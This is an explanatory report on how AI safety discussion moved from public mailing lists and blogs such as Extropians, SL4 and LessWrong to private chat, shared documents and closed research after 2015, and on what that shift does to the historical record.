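# The move of AI safety discussion to private channels and what it does to the historical record

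## What was the public record of AI safety before 2015, and what is an archival gap?

AI safety is the field concerned with keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including harm from people losing control of it. From the second half of the 1990s until about 2015, people who worried about such systems, and people who thought the worry misplaced, did much of their arguing on public mailing lists and blogs that anyone could read and copy. Since then, a large but unmeasured part of the discussion has moved to shared documents, chat services, private email and social media. The people who moved had good reasons and benefited from moving. The move also changed what later historians can look up, and what newcomers can find out about how researchers came to their views.

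In this report, the *public record* means writing that anyone could read when it was written and that anyone can still find and cite. A *private channel* is one that people can read only if they have an invitation, belong to a group or work for a particular employer. An email thread is the simplest example. Before 2015, most of the public record of AI safety came from two mailing lists and two blogs.

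### The lists and the blogs

The Extropians mailing list is the oldest of the four. The Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation, ran it for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human life and abilities beyond their present limits. A mailing list emails each message to every subscriber, and many lists also keep a web archive of the messages. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post on the blog LessWrong, reproduces a list of notable members that includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known early writer on the dangers of AI. Members argued about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), nanotechnology, morality and politics as well as AI. Someone who later searched the archive for an essay, announced in *a double feature on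 the extropians*, was "constantly surprised" by how much of the present debate on AI and existential risk was already there in 1996.

Yudkowsky split a second mailing list off from the Extropians. He called it SL4, for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale of how startling ideas about future technology are. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. A subscriber's memoir, *my recollection of how this all got started*, describes the main subject as artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, and whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The subscriber came to agree with him but notes that others never did.

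Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among its early contributors. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued there at length over whether an AI could improve itself so fast that one project would outrun the rest of the world. Yudkowsky opened LessWrong in February 2009, seeding it with his Overcoming Bias posts, and it took over as the main meeting place. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, republished the 2008 debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Its licence lets anyone copy it for non-commercial use.

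Writers moved among these venues in public. Dai had founded a separate public list in 1998, the Everything List, to discuss the idea that all possible worlds exist. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, he told its members that he now spent most of his online discussion time at LessWrong, and he gave them the link. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* follows him from the Extropians (1997–2003) through SL4 (2002–2008) to LessWrong (2009 onwards). This record could be compiled online, but it mainly includes threads that Dai started, so it probably misses some substantial replies he wrote in other people's threads.

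### What made this writing usable as a source

Each email on the old mailing lists was labelled with its sender, subject and time. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) collects posts from a September 1998 debate with the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge about whether people can predict anything about minds far beyond their own. Vinge used "singularity" to mean the point after which such minds set the course of events. The first message, by the cryptographer Hal Finney, has his name, a subject line, and a time exact to the second (18:02:39 on 7 September, with the time zone). Finney also noted that he had posted the same text on 21 July, which gives historians a date to check if they want to know when he first made the point. The page refers readers to the list's archive for the remaining messages.

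Subscribers quoted the passage they disputed and wrote their answer underneath, so a single message often contains both sides of a disagreement. The software that built the Extropians web archive also sorted messages by author, date and thread. *Extropians By Subject*, the archive's index for August 2000, lists 1,633 messages.

Outsiders could download the Extropians archive and build on it without an invitation from the Extropy Institute. One programmer made an interactive version from raw messages that were already online, about 130,000 of them, written by some 2,000 people over roughly eight years. With a language model's help in writing the code, the programmer grouped the messages by topic, linked each author's messages together and added a glossary of old jargon. After Adrian Tymes, a long-time subscriber, pointed out that the list had continued on a new platform with its own archive,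 the collection grew to 256,000 messages covering 20 years.

Public writing still deteriorates over time. The institute's website had become slow and broken by the time Deku-shrub, a LessWrong user, pieced together most of its magazine's issues from 1988 to 1996. Most links in the old Extropians messages no longer work, so the interactive version links to the Internet Archive's saved copies. Dates can also be wrong. In the index for August 2000, the latest message is dated 7 February 2036, presumably because of a faulty computer clock. Rice had heard that a poll settled the name "Less Wrong" but could not find the poll.

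### The archival gap and its four forms

An *archival gap* is the part of a past discussion that later historians cannot consult, whatever the reason. The reason determines whether anyone can do something about the gap. The examples in the table are invented.

| Form | What it means | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed record | The record still exists, but its holder does not open it to outsiders. | A laboratory keeps a 2019 memo on its servers and refuses every request to read it. |
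| Unsearchable record | The record is nominally open, but nobody can find or collect it in a systematic way. | A researcher makes her best objection deep in a public thread that no search tool reaches. |
| Destroyed record | Someone made the record, and no known copy survives. | A group deletes its chat history when its grant ends, and no member has saved it. |
| Unwritten discussion | People talked in a meeting or a call and left no text. | Four colleagues abandon a project over lunch, and nobody notes why. |

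The holder of a closed record can open it years later, or a court can order its release. Better tools can make an unsearchable record searchable. Historians have only the fragments of a destroyed record that people quoted or forwarded elsewhere, and only participants' memories of an unwritten discussion. Outsiders often cannot tell which case they face, because a missing document looks the same to them whether its owner locked it away or deleted it.

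### The past was partly private too

The Extropians mailing list, which carried some of the early discussion, was private at first. Burch (1998), in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*, recalled that in its first years it was open only to members of the Extropy Institute and other paying subscribers. The fee disappeared only about 1995. In August 1996 a subscriber asked whether a complete archive existed. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, replied that the old rules barred anyone from forwarding a message without its author's permission, so publishing any archive would mean asking a very large number of people. He considered anything of value from those years "essentially lost". More (1996), the institute's president, confirmed in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* that the first five years had no archive and that the current one was a couple of weeks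 old.

Yudkowsky learned of the loss three years later. His reply, *Re: Nextropians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), compares it, largely in capital letters, to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. CryptoCoinsNews, a trade publication, quotes Finney writing more calmly in 2006 that the list had lost some of the most engaging discussion its members could remember because of its early policy of "quasi-secrecy" about archives.

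The record of these five years looks destroyed, but some of it may survive. When subscribers complained about the loss, More (1996), in *Re: History/archive of list*, suggested that they repost old messages they thought valuable, so some of them had presumably kept copies. If any of those copies still exist, that part of the record is closed rather than destroyed. A little material also left the list at the time. In June 1994 Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded the list's statistics to Cypherpunks, a cryptography mailing list whose archive still has the message. The Extropians list later reversed its policy, and the rules in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, from October 1996, warned members to expect that others might forward what they wrote.

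Even after the Extropians list had opened up, its members set up new closed groups. In April 1999, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced a list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. Yudkowsky approved each subscriber himself. Members had to treat any message not marked "public" as semi-confidential, and he would remove anyone who publicised one. He wanted philosophy, ethics and debate about whether a given future was desirable to stay on the public Extropians list, and business proposals, requests for money and subjects too sensitive for open discussion to go to the restricted one. The surviving public archive should therefore be a better record of these people's arguments than of their plans. *Singularitarians policy* (Yudkowsky, 1999) suggested a weekly summary for outsiders with names and proprietary ideas removed, which would have shown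 roughly what the group discussed but not who had proposed it. His public messages of that time ended with the disclaimer "Unless otherwise specified, I'm not telling you everything I think I know."

SL4 also had a live chat room. A page of the SL4 website, which survives as a copy on Dai's own site, advertises a dozen or more people in the room at any hour. The room ran on IRC, an early text chat system whose servers do not normally keep conversations, so a record exists only if a participant saved one. The SL4 memoir describes the mailing list going quiet after a couple of years, around the time the regulars began to gather on IRC. People also met in person, as at the "rationality minicamp" that Rice lists for the summer of 2011, but such events enter the public record only when somebody writes them up. People did not post their private email either.

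The change around 2015 was therefore in how much of the discussion was private. Some always had been, but before then the public lists and blogs carried enough of the argument that a reader could follow its main lines without an invitation. Nobody counted the private messages of 1999 or 2009, so we can only judge the earlier proportion roughly. Evidence for later years is a little better, and includes the 2016 LessWrong survey of where the site's readers had gone.

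In a small departure from LessWrong in 2014, some people set up a separate Google Group for technical work on "friendly AI", the older name for AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. Google Groups hosts mailing lists with a web archive, and each group's owner chooses whether non-members can read it. An open group can last. The *Everything List*, for example, still showed visitors 5,812 conversations in January 2026, with new messages that month. It is unclear whether visitors can still read the 2014 group. If its owner has left it open, it is an obscure part of the public record. If not, it is a closed record, and LessWrong does not show what the group's members said there.

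### The newer channels

In September 2015 LessWrong members announced their own Slack channel. Slack is a chat service, used mostly by workplaces, in which each group has a "workspace" that only its members can read. Discord is a similar service that first became popular with video game players, where anyone can create a "server" with text and voice channels and invite others by link. Google Docs is an online word processor in which several people can write and comment on a document at once, and the document's owner decides who can open it.

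A mailing list sends every subscriber a full copy of each message, so the text can outlive the list's own server as long as one subscriber keeps old mail. A Slack channel or Google Doc normally stays on the provider's servers, where members view it. Its survival therefore depends heavily on account holders and on retention rules, the settings or contract terms that fix how long a service keeps messages and files.

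Researchers who want to collect material from such a platform in bulk usually need its API (application programming interface), which lets software request data from the service. The company that runs the platform decides who may use the API, how much data they may take and at what price, and it can change those terms later. The builder of the Extropians site faced no such restrictions because the messages were plain files that anyone could download.

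## Where did the discussion go after 2015, and how much of it moved?

Most people who left LessWrong went first to other websites, many of them public. The later move into shared documents, workplace chat and invitation-only groups is harder to date because outsiders see little of those channels.

### Blogs, Facebook, Tumblr and the first Slack group

LessWrong began to lose its main writers before 2015. According to a history of the site on the EA Forum, a public discussion site for effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways of helping others), Yudkowsky turned mainly to writing fan fiction around 2013. In February 2013 Scott Alexander, another regular contributor, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, where anyone could read the posts and the long comment threads.

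By 2016 Yudkowsky was posting mostly on Facebook, where the author of each post decides who can see it. Others wrote on Tumblr, a blogging service whose posts are mostly public but easy to remove. In early 2016, for example, su3su2u1, a pseudonymous critic of MIRI, deleted a Tumblr account, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*.

One member who wanted to revive LessWrong complained that discussion had spread across the old site, the Slate Star Codex comments, personal blogs, the EA Forum, Facebook and IRC, so people were missing one another's good articles. Most of those places were public, but a reader now had to follow half a dozen of them to keep up with arguments that had once been on a single blog.

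The LessWrong Slack was closed to non-members. Elo (2015) announced it on 4 September in *Lesswrong real time chat*, after a trial of about two weeks, and asked anyone who wanted to join to send an email address. One early member preferred it to IRC because people could hold several conversations at once in separate channels and ignore the ones that bored them. Elo also posted reviews of some weeks' Slack conversation on LessWrong, so a little of it reached the public record.

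The group grew and later declined. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong Slack*, members sent 1,500 to 2,500 messages a week in November 2019. By April 2024 they sent between none and 200 a week, the group had stopped taking new members, and the regulars mostly used other servers. At the 2019 rate, members would have written about 100,000 messages in a year, not far short of the 130,000 in the programmer's first collection from the Extropians list, which covers eight years. But chat messages are usually much shorter than emails, and only one of at least twenty channels was about AI.

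### What the 2016 survey found

The 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey is the best attempt to find out where the site's readers had gone. It began as market research for a new website aimed at the same people, so the organiser asked many questions about what was wrong with LessWrong and what a successor should offer. The organiser also invited people who had left the site. In all, 3,083 people responded, more than twice as many as in the previous survey.

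Few respondents still wrote on LessWrong. Of the 2,030 who said how often they commented, 1,718 (84.6%) had not commented that year. That figure exaggerates the decline, because 1,120 respondents had only read the site and never registered an account. Among the rest, roughly a third had commented within the year. The proportion of respondents without an account was 19 percentage points higher than in 2014, as we would expect when an organiser invites readers of other sites.

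Respondents also marked which of more than twenty listed communities they were active in. The organiser published the results as percentages of all respondents, apparently the 3,070 left after discarding 13 faulty responses. Only 1,950 people answered this question, so the last column of the table recalculates the percentages from that number.

| Community | Active members | Published percentage | Percentage of those who answered |
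|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 832 | 27.1% | 42.7% |
| LessWrong | 353 | 11.5% | 18.1% |
| Tumblr | 350 | 11.4% | 17.9% |
| LessWrong meetups | 215 | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Private "rationalist" groups | 192 | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| LessWrong Facebook group | 171 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| Other "rationalist" Facebook | 150 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| LessWrong IRC channel | 76 | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| Twitter | 59 | 1.9% | 3.0% |
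| LessWrong Slack | 55 | 1.8% | 2.8% |

Slate Star Codex and Tumblr, the two most popular destinations, were mostly public, as were several Reddit forums that each had between 230 and 274 active members among the respondents. On these numbers, LessWrong's readers had mainly scattered among public sites by 2016, and about one in ten of those who answered also belonged to a private group.

The survey is weak evidence about AI safety researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the whole field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022, six years after the survey, so most of the 3,083 respondents cannot have worked in it. Many were not especially interested in AI either. When asked how much a successor to LessWrong should focus on AI, 454 people wanted less focus than before and 184 wanted more.

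The respondents also chose themselves. Someone who had moved to a private group and stopped reading public blogs was unlikely to hear about the survey, so it probably undercounts such people. A survey that invites readers of more sites would get more responses even if nobody had moved, so the doubled response doesn't by itself support the organiser's view that the community was alive and had moved elsewhere.

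The question about membership was vague as well. Only 353 people marked themselves as active on LessWrong, but 668 said they had "never left". Some of them were probably thinking of the community and its meetups, but the organiser calculated that this would still leave about a quarter of the 668 unexplained. Nobody asked how much people wrote in each place, so a member of a private group might have read one message a month or spent every evening there. The organiser half regretted offering the "private groups" option without asking for details. Without them, we do not know whether any of the 192 people who chose it discussed AI in their groups.

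### Google Docs, workplaces, Discord and Twitter

Researchers' conversations were probably mostly private before those of the wider readership were. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that now runs LessWrong, says that in 2017 it was practically impossible, or took more than 200 hours, to learn AI alignment (the part of AI safety that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) from public writing. It says the field depended instead on personal conversations with a few researchers, mainly those around MIRI and Paul Christiano, who was developing his own approach to alignment. Lightcone has an interest in making 2017 sound bad, because it takes credit for the improvement since then. Still, its account fits what Wei Dai saw in 2019, when he asked LessWrong readers why so much discussion was taking place in private Google Docs.

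Workplace chat grew as more people took paid jobs in AI safety. McAleese estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time in the field in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, and that about 600 of the 1,100 did technical research. Employees of a laboratory or research institute normally talk to colleagues on their employer's Slack workspace or something similar. Much of what they write there, such as remarks about a failed experiment or next week's schedule, would never have appeared on a blog. The growth of these workspaces therefore includes a lot of new private writing as well as discussion that moved. We would need to read the messages to separate the two.

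Discord became popular with LessWrong's readers around 2017. In *lesswrong discord*, a member announced a server for the site after seeing similar ones for Slate Star Codex and the Tumblr group do well. The member thought that LessWrong itself no longer worked as a place for conversation and that the Facebook and Skype groups were doing very badly. A critic objected that another chat service would split the community again, and suggested Matrix, an open system that could connect to both IRC and Slack. A supporter of the new server agreed that Matrix was better and expected Discord to collapse once its investors saw that nobody would pay for it, but argued that people had to gather where there was already a crowd. Nobody in the exchange seems to have worried about what would happen to the messages.

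Anyone with the link could join that server, so it was easier to enter than an employer's Slack, though it was still a private channel.

Twitter (called X since 2023), by contrast, later became one of the main places where researchers argued in short public messages, though only 59 respondents had marked it in 2016. The posts were nominally open to everyone, so moving there did not in itself make the discussion private, but they are hard to find and collect afterwards.

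Some discussion also moved to in-person conversation, most of which is not written down. Lightcone's interviews with LessWrong users after the site's revival suggested that difficulty finding collaborators and getting detailed feedback held them back more than any problem a website could fix. From mid-2021 Lightcone put much of its effort into physical spaces, first an office in downtown Berkeley and later Lighthaven, a conference campus of about 30,000 square feet. Robertson, who helps maintain the directory AISafety.com, counts more than 100 in-person AI safety communities worldwide.

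### The groups that describe themselves in public

Many private groups advertise for members, so outsiders can at least learn that they exist. The largest seems to be the AI Alignment Slack. AISafety.com's directory, *In-person AI safety communities* (2026), also covers online groups and gives each group's platform and rough level of activity. It describes PauseAI, for example, as an activist movement with local chapters and members on Discord, Facebook, Reddit, Telegram and WhatsApp. The table lists the main groups that have some public description.

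| Group | Platform | Published size or activity |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Slack | Slack | "Thousands" of members, very active |
| AI Safety Fundamentals (a provider of courses) | Slack | "Hundreds" of members |
| Rob Miles AI Safety (for viewers of his YouTube channel) | Discord | No size given, very active |
| PauseAI | Discord and others | No size given, very active |
| LessWrong Slack | Slack | 0 to 200 messages a week in April 2024, closed to new members |

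The "thousands" comes from *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, the front page of the same site, and the "hundreds" from AI Safety Fundamentals itself. Both are invitations written to make a group sound worth joining, and neither gives an exact count or a date. Membership is also a poor measure of how much people talk, since many members of a chat group never post. Membership numbers can also go out of date quickly, as happened with LessWrong's own Slack.

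There are many smaller groups. At one update, a volunteer directory of AI safety communities had grown to 49 online entries and 12 student groups, and another volunteer listed about 40 university groups. Entries on such lists range from busy servers to abandoned ones, so the counts measure how many groups people founded, not how much they wrote in them.

Some groups restrict entry much more tightly. AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, has a Slack for its participants. The website of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours mentions an invitation-only Google Group for technical AI safety. One organiser planned a chat group for people who could prove they had directed at least $10,000 to alignment work. Research teams also have their own Slack and Discord groups. A person who listed channels for newcomers deliberately described these groups only vaguely, because the groups might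 not want their existence known. The directories depend on groups that want to be found, so they are most likely to leave out the places where established researchers talk to one another.

### The revival of public forums

While these private groups were growing, public discussion recovered. Members began trying to revive LessWrong in 2016, and a new version opened for public testing on 20 September 2017, with a full-time team working on it. The AI Alignment Forum, a public site for alignment research, followed in 2018. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the site's test version to 10 July and its official launch to 29 October. The founders wanted leading researchers to discuss new ideas there and newcomers to learn from them. Every post on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, so adding the two sites' totals would count the same posts twice.

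The forums led researchers to publish some writing that had been private. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said in 2021 that LessWrong had made him happier to publish several previously private dialogues, and to post unpolished work in general. Lightcone also points to Alex Zhu's 2018 explanation of Christiano's research. Zhu might have worked just as hard to understand Christiano's views without a forum, but Yudkowsky and other researchers could not have read the result.

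In its 2024 appeal for donations, Lightcone reported that activity on LessWrong was four to five times its 2017 level on almost every measure, and about twice the old site's peak. The comparison with the peak is fairer, because activity in 2017 was close to its lowest. Lightcone put the growth at roughly 30,000 additional posts and 100,000 additional comments, with about 50 million words in each group. Many of the measures had fallen since peaking in 2023, which Lightcone attributed to the end of a surge in interest that followed the launch of ChatGPT and Yudkowsky's warnings about AI in *Time* magazine and elsewhere.

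Much of this growth was in posts about AI. In 2021 none of LessWrong's six main subject tags covered more than 30% of its posts. From April 2022 the number of AI posts rose steeply, while most other subjects stayed level. Activity on the EA Forum rose from the end of 2018 to a peak in late 2022 and then fell, and AI safety was its most common topic from March 2023 onwards.

In 2025 LessWrong had almost twice as many visitors as in earlier years, and about 65% more visits and page views, according to Lightcone Infrastructure. Submissions of new content more than tripled, but much of that content broke the site's rules on AI-generated text, so anyone who uses raw submissions to measure human discussion will overestimate it. In *Raemon's Shortform*, Raemon, a moderator, wrote that he thought the moderators had about 30 new users to check each morning and rejected more than half of them for machine-written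 submissions. A colleague's table showed an average closer to eight rejected posts, apparently per day, which was still up from less than one.

We have no total for 2026, but people were still making important arguments in public that year. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, lists the site's highest-scoring posts of the year. The entries up to late May include Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, with 100 comments, and *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with 80. Another post criticises a paper from the AI company Anthropic for overstating its case. We cannot use the list to estimate how much was written about AI, because it includes only the posts readers liked best and some are about other subjects, such as measles and daycare illnesses.

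### A smaller share can still be a larger amount

Public discussion, meaning what people write where anyone can read it, can grow in volume while shrinking as a share of everything they write. Suppose researchers wrote 100 public messages and 100 private ones in some early year, and 400 public and 1,600 private ones ten years later. Public discussion would have quadrupled, while its share would have fallen from a half to a fifth.

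Something like this may have happened in AI safety. The public volume clearly rose after 2017, and in 2024 it was well above the old site's peak. This counts against any claim that public debate dried up after 2015, although it did weaken for a time. The field also grew quickly, and its new employees could talk privately at work. McAleese estimates that the field had almost three times as many full-time workers in 2025 as in 2022, while many measures of activity on LessWrong were lower in 2024 than in 2023. The public share of discussion could easily have fallen over those years, but the comparison does not prove it, because we do not know how much each worker wrote in private or how many LessWrong authors worked in the field.

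No one has measured the private share of the discussion for 2016 or any year since. Slack and Google could in principle count messages and documents, but they would have to decide which ones were about AI safety, and office conversations leave nothing to count. Group owners could publish their own totals, as the LessWrong Slack's members did, and someone could survey researchers about how much of their writing on the subject is open to outsiders. For now, we can say that the private part is large and that public writing grew alongside it.

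## Why did researchers choose private channels?

People who moved their discussions of AI safety into private channels often explained why in public, where others argued with them. Some had learned little from public comments or disliked having strangers pick over their rough ideas. Others feared that publishing might help someone build dangerous AI sooner, had employers who discouraged publishing, or felt they had no time to write. Several admitted that their choice had downsides for other people.

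### When public comments stop helping

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, used to publish a detailed explanation of every grant it made. In September 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that it no longer did so. It would still write about many grants and list nearly all of them in a public database with the date, amount and recipient. In rare cases it would withhold even those facts for a time, such as when opponents could use them to guess a grantee's tactics.

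Karnofsky used AI risk as an example of the drawbacks of openness. He had spent more than 70 hours, on top of other people's time, on two blog posts about why a philanthropist should fund work on the risks of advanced AI. The posts still gave only a broad outline, because his case rested on many long conversations with experts. They also put his organisation's reputation at risk, since some readers would think it alarmist and hostile to technology, and others would think it overconfident and obsessed with technology. He worried that a bad reputation would make it harder to hire people and to get criticism from the most knowledgeable experts.

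The organisation's programme officers, the staff who choose grants, used to write one document that both recommended a grant to colleagues and explained it to the public. By 2016 they wrote only for colleagues and other staff wrote the public version, so every public explanation took extra work. The reasoning behind a grant with no public write-up therefore probably survives in closed internal records.

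Karnofsky went further in a 2017 post on the EA Forum. Ten years earlier, as an outsider, he had accused large foundations of astonishing arrogance for keeping their data and reasoning confidential. He believed then that useful knowledge was widely spread and nobody could predict who would have it. After nearly a decade of publishing his own reasoning, first at GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public, he struggled to think of a case in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed his mind. He wrote that the useful criticism came from a small number of well-informed people who followed the work closely and usually got to know him or his colleagues.

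Karnofsky also suggested that people may value public discussion while they are outsiders who need information, and lose interest once they are insiders who can get it by asking. He thought this explained part of his own change of mind, but that his other reasons mattered more.

Several readers replied that he had mainly considered how publishing affected his own organisation, when much of the benefit had gone to them. One said its published research had saved months of duplicated work, and others began their own investigations with its reports. Another compared the organisation with academics, who publish partly to spread what they know. As an organisation gains expertise, it needs outside feedback less, but outsiders benefit more from reading its work.

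A reader called John questioned how Karnofsky had counted. Someone might read the public posts, become absorbed in the subject, write to the staff and end up as a trusted adviser. Karnofsky would credit that person's advice to private conversation, although public writing had first drawn them in. Karnofsky agreed that this had happened in some cases. He thought it justified publishing enough to attract such people, which takes much less work than explaining every decision and answering every critic.

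Vipul Naik, another reader, objected that Karnofsky had tried only one style of openness and blamed the public for the results. Naik thought many of the organisation's recent posts were too vague to argue with. Four posts he considered vague had drawn 1, 1, 6 and 8 comments, while four specific ones had drawn 7, 14, 17 and 27. The sample is small, and Naik picked the posts himself. Another reader thought that flawed posts attract more comments than good ones. If so, the counts are a poor measure of how useful the comments were.

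Karnofsky shared one of his critics' worries, wondering how the next generation of well-informed critics would develop "if all substantive conversations are happening offline". A reader called this a grave concern and asked whose job it was to solve it, and nobody gave a definite answer. The problem is hard to solve because an author who publishes gives up time and reputation, while much of the benefit goes to newcomers the author may never meet.

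People with the right contacts can manage without publication. One reader said another foundation had sent him its grant write-ups, which he found extremely useful, but refused to let him post them. It shared them only with a few like-minded foundations and gave much the same reasons as Karnofsky.

### Drafts among chosen readers

Karnofsky said he would have liked public discussion to include more rough, exploratory thinking, but that the risks made private conversation a better place for it. Many researchers seem to have reached the same view about their drafts. In early 2019 Wei Dai, who had been writing on public mailing lists since the 1990s, asked LessWrong's readers why the AI safety drafts he was invited to comment on in Google Docs often drew about ten times as many comments as a typical post on the Alignment Forum. Some commenters only corrected typos, but there was also a lot of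 serious argument, some of it from people who almost never wrote on public forums.

Dai's figure was an impression, and authors may have invited him to drafts with unusually lively discussion, but his complaint did not depend on the exact ratio. He objected that authors left out comments they disagreed with or had no room for, so the public never saw those arguments. He preferred to comment in public, where his comments would not go to waste, and did not understand why others felt differently.

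Raemon, the LessWrong moderator, gave two explanations: people could speak more freely in private, and Google Docs was a better tool for working on a text. People who represented an organisation or knew something confidential had to be careful in public, but he thought trust mattered more often than secrecy. Someone who makes a careless remark in public may attract critics who misunderstand it or just want to win an argument. The author must then spend hours on a side issue or appear to dodge the criticism, and onlookers cannot tell that the author has already answered it ten times elsewhere.

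Others described smaller burdens of the same kind. One commenter needed three to five times as long to polish a comment for a public forum, and often lost the desire to write it. People who knew him well wouldn't assume he was sure when he wrote that AIs might carry out some complicated sequence of actions, but in public he felt he had to add tedious qualifications. Another guessed that people were franker in a Google Doc because nobody could downvote their comments, as readers can on LessWrong.

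Google Docs also made criticism easier to use. Readers can comment on a specific sentence and suggest new wording, and the author can revise as the comments come in. On a blog, the author has to collect the comments, write a second version and ask everyone to look again.

One participant who preferred private drafts said that the practice was older than Google Docs and depended mainly on the author choosing the readers. He could pick the best critics, rely on existing relationships in which each side took the other's criticism seriously, and make embarrassing mistakes out of sight. Public mistakes would stay on record in internet archives and screenshots. He thought the whole field gained when a small group refined an idea before the author staked their reputation on the published version. He wanted sharper disagreement over published work, because the easy mistakes should have been fixed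 by then.

One participant did not think wasted comments were a great problem, since commenters could rewrite their private criticism as a public reply. Another replied that in practice people don't. The second point seems stronger to me, because rewriting a comment takes effort, and publicly disputing the published version may annoy an author who had asked for help.

Even this defender of private drafts conceded that some people who would benefit from a good network of critics could not get into one. He hoped that members would watch the public forums and invite promising outsiders. One participant on the edge of such a network was anxious about commenting in Google Docs, because one foolish remark might end the invitations and mean missing good arguments or whole articles. This person had seen about two important drafts, still unpublished, only after hearing of them by accident and asking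 for access. In response, another participant revised the idea that private spaces feel safer, suggesting that this might be true for authors but less so for commenters.

Researchers also used shared documents to make plans. Raemon said that Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, strongly encouraged people to write a plan down, show it to one or two people and then share it more widely. A paper drafted this way usually leaves a published version, even if the comments are no longer visible, but a plan leads to a decision or a new project, so outsiders may have no text to look for. The restricted Singularitarians list of 1999 probably left the same kind of gap in the record.

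Raemon accepted that hidden comments wasted a lot of potential. He thought the main thing Google Docs lacked was a one-click way to publish a finished document with its comments. LessWrong's developers were considering a similar feature for the site but could not promise it.

### MIRI closes its research

An *information hazard* is true information whose spread could cause harm. In AI safety, people usually worry that an idea meant to make AI safe will help others make it more powerful before anyone knows how to control it. Researchers call work that makes AI more powerful *capabilities* research.

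In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety. Nate Soares, the executive director, gave five reasons in a post that other staff had helped to write:

- MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk that AI would destroy humanity.
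- Half-confused early ideas would be of little use to a wider audience.
- Researchers would have important insights sooner if they did not have to explain themselves or justify their intuitions to outsiders.
- Ideas about alignment might also help capabilities research, and people thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
- Even if such a worry later seemed silly, staff could share an idea with colleagues at once and assess its dangers only before a wider release.

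Much of this list would apply to harmless research. Historians, for example, might also work faster if nobody expected them to explain half-formed ideas. Soares compared MIRI's work to the journals of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but recorded it in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Most scientists could ignore the journals and wait until James Clerk Maxwell had turned the ideas into a few equations.

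To explain the danger, Soares used two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower bound on each result, so users know how large the error could be. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster, and if MIRI's discoveries resembled it, it would be best to publish them widely. Probability theory cannot sort photographs of cats by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop machine learning that can. If MIRI's discoveries were more like probability theory, publishing them might speed up the development of the systems MIRI feared. Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which kind they would be, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

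Soares's evidence that secrecy helped came from MIRI researchers, including himself. MIRI had tried "closed" retreats and rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would leave without a tedious approval process. Researchers reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there. These reports show how people felt while working, but MIRI did not report comparing the ideas that open and closed groups produced, and people who had chosen to work in a closed room might be inclined to think well of it. Soares said he was describing his own thinking, not offering an argument that should persuade everyone.

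He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, get scientific feedback and persuade donors that its work deserved support. Outside researchers would lose insights they could have built on, and some might waste time rediscovering them. Keeping secrets would also take effort and cause social friction. MIRI had not adopted the policy earlier because it had needed money and public attention more.

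Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent research organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the decision would at least give other researchers data on the consequences. OpenAI had written in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing in future.

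In *On MIRI's new research directions*, a LessWrong discussion of the announcement, one reader came to support the secrecy policy as an aid to concentration after thinking about successful people's advice on ignoring distractions. Another commenter thought the secrecy would hinder recruitment and the wider exchange of ideas, but did not worry that MIRI would abuse it. A third was less trusting, and pointed out that an organisation might also publish nothing because it had produced nothing worth publishing, or because its members enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these reasons applies.

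### What came of the closed research

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had sought new foundations for AI, designed from the start to be transparent and controllable, as an alternative to modern machine learning methods. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether the cause was their own execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

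Ambitious research usually fails, and open research on the same idea might have failed too, so the failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. But with open research, an outsider might have spotted the flaw sooner or helped the work go better. Without the details, outsiders can't tell which of Soares's three possible causes was the real one. Publishing what the team tried could also save other researchers from repeating it.

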